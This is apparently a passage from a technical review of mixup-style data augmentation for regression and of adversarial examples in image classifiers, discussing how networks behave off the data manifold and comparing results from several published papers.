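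Mixing inputs with similar targets helps when the true function stays near that value between them. It fails when the function rises and falls between them. For the target $x^2$, the inputs $0.8$ and $-0.8$ have the same target, and mixing them equally puts the label $0.64$ at zero, where the true value is $0$. With the target $\cos2\theta$ on CIRCLE, opposite points have identical targets, so C-Mixup retains every pair that causes the conflict at the centre.

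Kaufman and Azencot (2025), in *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression*, compare their method, CEMS, with published results for C-Mixup. CEMS treats each input and its target as one point on a joint manifold. It finds nearby examples, estimates the tangent directions from them, and fits a quadratic function to describe how the manifold bends away from its tangent space. It then takes a random step in the tangent space and uses the quadratic function to bring the new point back towards the manifold. FOMA, an earlier method by the same researchers, also starts from the tangent directions but shrinks the examples' coordinates perpendicular to them.

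The table gives some of the root-mean-square errors, averaged over three runs. The task is to predict noise from wing sections in Airfoil, air pollution in NO2, and the reaction times of computer-game players in SkillCraft. SkillCraft's test set has a different distribution from its training set.

| Method | Airfoil | NO2 | Exchange rates | SkillCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.901 | 0.537 | 0.024 | 6.147 |
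| Mixup | 3.730 | 0.528 | 0.024 | 6.460 |
| C-Mixup | 2.717 | 0.509 | 0.020 | 5.201 |
| FOMA | 1.471 | 0.512 | 0.013 | not reported |
| CEMS | 1.455 | 0.507 | 0.014 | 5.142 |

Plain mixup made predictions considerably worse on Airfoil and SkillCraft, but mixing examples with similar targets made them better than using no mixup. The benefit of curvature is less clear. CEMS and FOMA perform almost equally on the first three datasets, and C-Mixup has a lower error than CEMS on a crime dataset ($0.123$ against $0.128$). Kaufman and Azencot took the other methods' results from the original papers instead of rerunning them, so differences in tuning could explain some of the gaps.

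CEMS has almost the opposite aim to mixup, because it tries to place new examples on the manifold. From $(1,0)$ on CIRCLE, a tangent step of $0.2$ with the quadratic correction leads to $(0.98,\,0.2)$, which is $0.0002$ from the circle. Without the correction, the distance is $0.02$. Better coverage of $M$ can improve ordinary test error, but it does not determine the normal derivative. The quadratic fit also needs more neighbours in higher dimensions. For a 30-dimensional manifold, it has 495 coefficients for each normal coordinate, so it needs about that many neighbours unless an extra penalty makes up for missing ones.

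El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *Mixup Regularization*, mix predictions instead of inputs. Their method, ProbMix, is for networks that predict a whole probability distribution. It evaluates the network at $x_i$ and at $x_j$, then combines the two distributions by raising them to the powers $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ and multiplying. For Gaussian predictions with equal variance, the combined mean is

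$$\lambda f(x_i)+(1-\lambda)f(x_j).$$

The ProbMix loss compares the combined mean of the network's predictions with a mixed target. For a linear model, this mean equals $f$ at the mixed input, and El-Laham and colleagues prove that ProbMix then coincides with mixup. For a nonlinear model, the two methods can differ, because ProbMix evaluates the network only at training inputs. On CIRCLE, $x_1+10(\lVert x\rVert^2-1)$ and $x_1$ have the same ProbMix loss because they agree at those inputs. ProbMix therefore avoids manifold intrusion, but it lacks mixup's direct constraint on the function off the manifold.

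A further version, M-ProbMix, combines distributions at a hidden layer. It extends manifold mixup, which averages the hidden features of two inputs and passes the result through the remaining layers. Both methods constrain those later layers at points between feature vectors, but an input halfway between $x_i$ and $x_j$ need not have the averaged features. According to *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), manifold mixup does at least as well as mixup on images. On Airfoil its error was $3.063$, lower than mixup's but higher than ordinary training's.

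El-Laham and colleagues tested their methods on eight public regression datasets with 20 splits each. They scored the predicted distributions by negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors, so lower is better. On concrete strength data, the average scores were $4.50$ for ordinary training, $3.71$ for mixup, $3.50$ for ProbMix and $3.35$ for M-ProbMix. On yacht data, they were $0.44$ for ordinary training, $1.70$ for mixup, $1.39$ for ProbMix and $0.27$ for M-ProbMix. The scores often varied more between splits than between methods. In a smaller test, networks learned a noisy cubic function from inputs between $-4$ and $4$ and had to predict it between $4$ and $6$. Mixup had a lower squared error there than ordinary training but a much worse likelihood, so it was overconfident outside the training range.

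### The regions that mixup and adversarial training constrain

Mixup can constrain the function far from every training input, but only on segments between inputs, whereas adversarial training constrains it in every direction within $\varepsilon$ of an input. The table compares them on CIRCLE for $\varepsilon=0.1$, with target $\cos\theta$ and data all around the circle.

| | Mixup | Adversarial training |
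|---|---|---|
| Region on STRIP | segment between the two inputs | disc of radius 0.1 around each input |
| Normal weight $b$ on STRIP | free | 0 |
| Region on CIRCLE | disc of radius 1 | ring between radii 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Normal derivative at $(1,0)$ | 1, from the inside | close to 0 |
| Value at the centre | 0 | free |
| Value at $(1.1,\,0)$ | free | close to 1 |

Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest combining mixup with adversarial training to resist stronger attacks. Together the methods would supply labels over more of the space, though still none at $(1.5,\,0)$. They also assign different labels where their regions overlap. At $(0.9,\,0)$, every mixed label is $0.9$, while adversarial training keeps the target $1$ from the input $(1,0)$. A network trained on both losses has to compromise there, and the result depends on the weight of each loss.

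Mixup and adversarial training overlap less in high dimensions. If the mixed photographs of dogs and churches fill at most 61 of 12,288 dimensions, mixup leaves at least 12,227 directions free at a typical mixed point. Adversarial training constrains all of these directions near a training image, but not at a point halfway between two images that are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, unless another training image is within $\varepsilon$ of that point.

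## What image classifiers show away from the data

The accounts of what selects an extension predict different behaviour in trained networks. If training tended to produce extensions that are nearly constant along the normals, a small step off the data manifold would hardly change the output. If the initialization determined the extension, the output would change off the manifold, in directions that differ from one run to the next. If training tended to produce fragile extensions, the normal derivative would grow during training, and separately trained networks would be fragile in many of the same directions.

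Nearly all tests of these predictions use image classifiers, so most record whether the predicted class changes rather than how far a regression output would move. The tests are also limited because nobody knows the manifold of natural images. Researchers estimate it from neighbouring images or with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it, or they instead generate artificial images from a known formula.

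### Where adversarial perturbations point

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used both known and estimated manifolds. Their FONTS dataset shows the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. For a given letter and typeface, the resulting images form a six-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional pixel space. For EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, they approximated the manifold near an image by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

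They attacked small convolutional networks with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to $0.3$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how far each successful adversarial example lay from the manifold. On both datasets this distance almost equaled the length of the perturbation, and on FONTS the closest point of the manifold was nearly always the original image. The perturbations therefore left the manifold almost perpendicularly.

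This result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because random noise also leaves the manifold almost perpendicularly. A random direction in 784 dimensions has only about $\sqrt{6/784}$, or 9%, of its length along a six-dimensional manifold. The result shows that the networks change their answer within a short distance of the manifold, which counts against an extension that is nearly constant in the normal directions. But it doesn't show whether this sensitivity is left over from initialization or produced by training. The frozen first-layer weights of the flat theory are an unlikely cause, because a convolutional network applies the same small filters to the blank background and to the strokes.

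Stutz and colleagues searched over an image's latent coordinates for attacks that stay on the manifold, and counted an attack as successful only if the correct label stayed the same. These attacks were much harder to find than ordinary ones. As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except in adversarially trained networks. This is expected if the training data leave the function undetermined off the manifold.

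Kindermans and Staats (2022) took this test much further in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They generated 60 × 60 pixel images of a curve and trained a ResNet-34 to classify whether the curve crosses itself. Each image depends only on the positions of 100 points, so the images form a set of at most 200 dimensions in the 3,600-dimensional pixel space. A program computes the correct label of any curve, including one that an attack has altered. The network trained on 66 million images, none of them repeated.

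| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 98.75% |
| Strongest attack on the latent coordinates | 94.8% |
| Attack on the pixels, length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| The same pixel attack after training with noise | 92.84% |

A perturbation of length $0.15$ changes a typical pixel by only about $0.0025$. The network in the last row was trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $0.08$ on every pixel, and this noise has a typical length of $4.8$. The noise gave the network labels in a thick region around the manifold, much as in the noise experiments of He and colleagues, and most of the weakness disappeared. The remaining errors were mainly on curves close to the true border between the classes, which people also find hard to classify.

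Of the experiments described here, this one shows most clearly that ordinary training can leave a function badly behaved off the manifold, even with almost unlimited data. It contradicts the strong form of the smoothness view for this network. The experiment did not vary the starting weights, so it can't show whether the weakness was left over from them or developed during training.

*GeoDetect* (2026) studies models that map images and text to lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. Attacks moved image embeddings in directions in which clean embeddings rarely vary. This supports the off-manifold description, but the manifold here lies in the embedding space, so the result does not give the normal derivative with respect to the pixels.

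### Whether input gradients follow the manifold

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input gives a more direct measurement. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, split this gradient into parts tangent and normal to the data manifold and computed the tangent part's share of the total length. To know the tangent directions exactly, they trained an autoencoder with 10 latent dimensions on MNIST and used it to generate new digits, which lie on a 10-dimensional manifold in the 1,024-dimensional pixel space.

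The first column below gives the average share for each kind of gradient. The second is calculated from these averages using Pythagoras' theorem, so it is approximate.

| Direction | Tangent share of length | Normal share of length |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Gradient after ordinary training | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Gradient after adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.73 |

After ordinary training, the normal part of the gradient is about three times as long as the tangent part. But the manifold has 1,014 normal directions and only 10 tangent ones, so the typical slope in a single normal direction is about a third of that in a tangent direction. This is consistent with a mild preference for smoothness, but the many small normal slopes still add up to a steep direction that an attacker can follow.

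How the tangent share changed during training helps to distinguish the accounts. The share was no better than random before training, rose quickly in the early steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. If the normal part had kept its starting value while the tangent part roughly tripled, the share would have risen from $0.10$ to $0.31$. The leftover account can therefore explain the final value, but its simplest version does not predict the decline.

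The decline fits the view that continued training makes a function more fragile. But the share also falls if the tangent part shrinks while the normal part stays the same, which can happen as a network's output levels off around the training images. Measuring the lengths of the two parts separately during training would show which of them changed.

Adversarial training with a limit on Euclidean length raised the tangent share on all the datasets where Bordt and colleagues tested it, and it avoided the late decline. This is the direction of change expected from the gradient penalty derived for small $\varepsilon$. On the generated digits, the normal part still accounts for about 54% of the squared length, whereas in the ideal case a perfect regression fit would have no normal derivative. The ideal result need not apply to these classifiers, because they were trained for a finite time at a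 finite radius.

Gradients are harder to interpret for photographs. On CIFAR-10 the autoencoder used 144 latent numbers, which gives a random direction a tangent share of $0.22$. In the sample of images that Bordt and colleagues showed to volunteers, the average share for ordinary gradients was $0.27$, so on average these gradients were only slightly more aligned with the estimated manifold than a random direction.

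They also prove that an accurate classifier's gradients need not align with the manifold. In every dimension above one, they construct a dataset and a maximum-margin classifier that makes no test errors, yet whose gradient is tangent to the manifold at nearly half the inputs and normal to it at nearly half. Margin maximization alone therefore does not ensure that a network is insensitive to the normal directions.

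### Useful features or arbitrary weaknesses

Steepness in a thin direction can make a classifier more accurate if that direction helps to identify the class, like the beak in the example of birds and insects. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that reliance on such directions explains much of image classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples. They call a pattern a useful feature if it correlates with the label, and call a useful feature non-robust if a small perturbation can remove or reverse that correlation.

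Their model with two Gaussian classes shows the mechanism. Suppose the class centres are $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(-1,\,-0.1)$, and the two coordinates vary around them with standard deviations $1$ and $0.1$. The most accurate classifier divides each coordinate of the first centre by that coordinate's variance, which gives the weights $(1,\,10)$. It is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses only the first coordinate. But the more accurate classifier's boundary is only $0.2$ from each class centre, compared with $1$ for the simpler one.

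In this model, adversarial training leaves the estimated centres unchanged and replaces each variance $s$ by

$$\frac s2+\kappa+\sqrt{\kappa s+\frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $\kappa$ grows with the perturbation radius. With $\kappa=0.1$, the weights become about $(0.84,\,0.73)$. The boundary moves to a distance of $0.82$ from the centres, and accuracy drops to 86%. The thin coordinate carried real information, so a classifier that relies on it less has to give up some accuracy. This differs from STRIP, where the normal weight has no effect on accuracy at all.

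Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly, so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, but the network was right 63.3% of the time when they had chosen the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when each class had its own fixed wrong label.

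The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary photographs. These patterns vary within the data, so their directions are thin rather than exactly normal to the manifold. The result partly supports the fragility view, because the sensitivity comes from learning the task and not from the starting weights. But it does not show that training produces a steep extension where the data provide no information.

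Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, then constructed perturbations without these patterns. He trained eleven networks from different random starting weights and attacked one of them. His attack searched for an image that this network assigned to the target class but the other ten still classified correctly. He compared it with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, allowing each colour value to change by at most $8/255$.

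| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |

In the last row, he repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels. The network trained on his perturbed images learned those labels and hardly ever returned the correct ones, so it learned nothing about the true classes from the perturbations.

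The new attack works on one network but almost never on another with the same architecture and task, so some weaknesses depend on the particular training run. This supports the initialization view more directly than the other results do, but the weakness may not have been present in the starting function, since training can also amplify small random differences. The attack was designed to find weaknesses that other networks lack, so its success does not show how common such weaknesses are. Ordinary PGD attacks transferred to new networks about half the time, which suggests that many weaknesses have a shared cause in the data or the training method.

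Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on the whole data distribution. This is another case where the extension away from the data is not unique, as with the free weight $b$ in STRIP.

In his last example, wrong labels make a classifier fragile. The images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $1$, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to $0.9$ per pixel. But after a ResNet18 had trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, changes of only $0.01$ per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image. It had still been robust after one pass through the data. The fragility came from fitting the noise, as in Peng and Yang's regression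 theorem.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such perturbations exist and said they had never claimed that useful features explain every adversarial example, so both sides were partly right. Later work has mainly refined the distinction. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled, and reports that attacks built on robust networks transfer better than those built on standard ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that the original experiments tested the usefulness of non-robust features only in supervised classification. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations and treats "adversarial bugs", which are specific to one set of weights, as a separate kind of sample.

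### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

The experiments so far stay close to real or generated images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a preprint of March 2026, examine the rest of the space. For a class $c$, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all images to which it assigns that class with a probability above $0.9$:

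$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

To sample this set, they start from a noise image, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They change the image step by step to raise the probability of the class, and stop when that probability passes $0.9$. They repeat this from many noise images and estimate the dimension of the resulting collection of images.

One of their estimates is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances of the collection along its principal directions, then

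$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_j\lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Variances of $1$, $1$ and $0$ give a dimension of $2$, and variances of $1$, $0.1$ and $0.1$ give about $1.4$. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In high dimensions these distances are almost equal, so a ratio close to 1 indicates a high dimension. With limited samples, this method gives only a lower bound for very high-dimensional sets.

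| CIFAR-10, one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the standard network's confident set appears to extend in almost every direction. The paper's main figure compares a dimension of 3,060 for this set with about 20 for natural images. That comparison mixes the two estimates, but the gap is large under either one. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently assigns vastly more images to a class than a person would. They suggest that this causes adversarial examples, because if the set for "cat" extends through nearly all of image space, every image is close to it.

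A network's probabilities vary continuously, so a small enough change to an image in the set leaves it in the set. Strictly speaking, the set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The dimension estimates describe how widely the sampled images are spread, which depends on where the search begins. Uniform noise has the same variance in every direction, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still almost pure noise, and the estimate stays close to 3,072.

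An informal blog post, which its author calls an early version, makes a similar criticism. When the search started from images of a uniform colour, the participation ratio fell to about 3 and the nearest-neighbour estimate to about 13. A uniform colour consists of three numbers, so the participation ratio also matches the dimension of the set of starting images. Adding noise to natural images, while keeping them recognizable to a person, raised both estimates for the human set to about 250. The post also notes that a set can extend in many directions and come close to every image while having very little volume. Its author does not regard the low figures as correct either, but they show that the reported gap depends heavily on the method.

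This criticism applies less to the comparison between networks, because the search started from noise for all of them. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the estimated dimension fell as accuracy under attack rose. The search also had to move the noise further before a robust network became confident. The squared distance was about 600 for the sets of lowest dimension and close to zero for those of highest dimension. These two findings are closely related, since images that barely move must keep the spread of the noise. In the most robust networks, a few samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. These came from the classes with the lowest estimated dimensions, between 80 and 140.

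A noise image is typically at least 16 units from any CIFAR-10 photograph, while an attack that changes each value by up to $8/255$ moves an image by at most $1.7$. Adversarial training at this radius therefore does not directly constrain the network near pure noise, yet robust networks behave differently there from standard ones. The constraint near the data must affect the function farther away through the architecture and the training algorithm, which is an effect of implicit bias.

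The results are evidence against standard networks extending smoothly far from the data, because a small change to noise is enough to make them confident in a chosen class. Since the comparison is between trained networks, it doesn't show whether this fragility is left over from initialization or created by training. The link with robustness is also a correlation, and the 18 networks also differ in architecture and training data.

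Salvatore and colleagues found the same gap in larger images. For a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. They also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and found that its confident sets had similar dimensions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of meaningless letters. However, the researchers required a score of $0.6$, while ordinary photographs typically score about $0.3$ for simple descriptions, so the sampled set excludes most of the photographs they compare it with.

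### What higher resolution changes

If weak directions lie mostly off the manifold, adding pixels without adding content should create more of them. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026) by shrinking high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changes the number of pixels but keeps the content the same. Across several architectures, including some designed for robustness, attacks needed less distortion at higher resolution. Forcing a particular wrong class required only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this difference narrowed as resolution increased.

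One possible explanation is that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues examine a theorem by Shafahi and co-workers about images spread over the unit cube. For a class that the network assigns to less than half of the cube, a random image is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

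$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class. If the class is spread evenly, then $U=1$, and at $\varepsilon=1$ the bound is above 99%. If the class occupies only a thousandth of the volume, $U$ is at least 1,000 and the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. For data exactly on a manifold, $U$ is infinite.

They found that real image classes occupy a share of the volume that shrinks exponentially as resolution increases. The theorem's main assumption therefore fails for such data, and a robust classifier may exist. If one does, the growing weakness must come at least partly from which function training selects.

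As with the photographs of dogs and churches, how much the weakness grows depends on whether we measure an attack by its length or by its change per pixel. Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution of their curve images to 120 pixels a side and again trained with noise. For an attack of the same length, $0.15$, accuracy rose from $92.84\%$ to $96.50\%$. For an attack with the same change per pixel, which has length $0.30$, it fell from $92.84\%$ to $88.52\%$.

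The change per pixel is closer to what a person notices. The required change per pixel need not fall as resolution rises. A network that first averaged each block of pixels would need the same change per pixel at every resolution. The observed decline therefore shows that networks do not simply discard the extra directions that higher resolution adds.

Both the initialization view and the fragility view predict this. In a linear model with the usual random starting weights, the leftover normal weights have a length close to 1 however many pixels there are. An attack of fixed length therefore remains effective as the number of pixels grows, even though it changes each pixel less. The dimension-gap theory of Haldar and colleagues predicts a similar trend from margin maximization. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of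 the networks. Repeating the comparison with smaller starting weights at each resolution would help separate these explanations. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on MNIST, but only at a single resolution.
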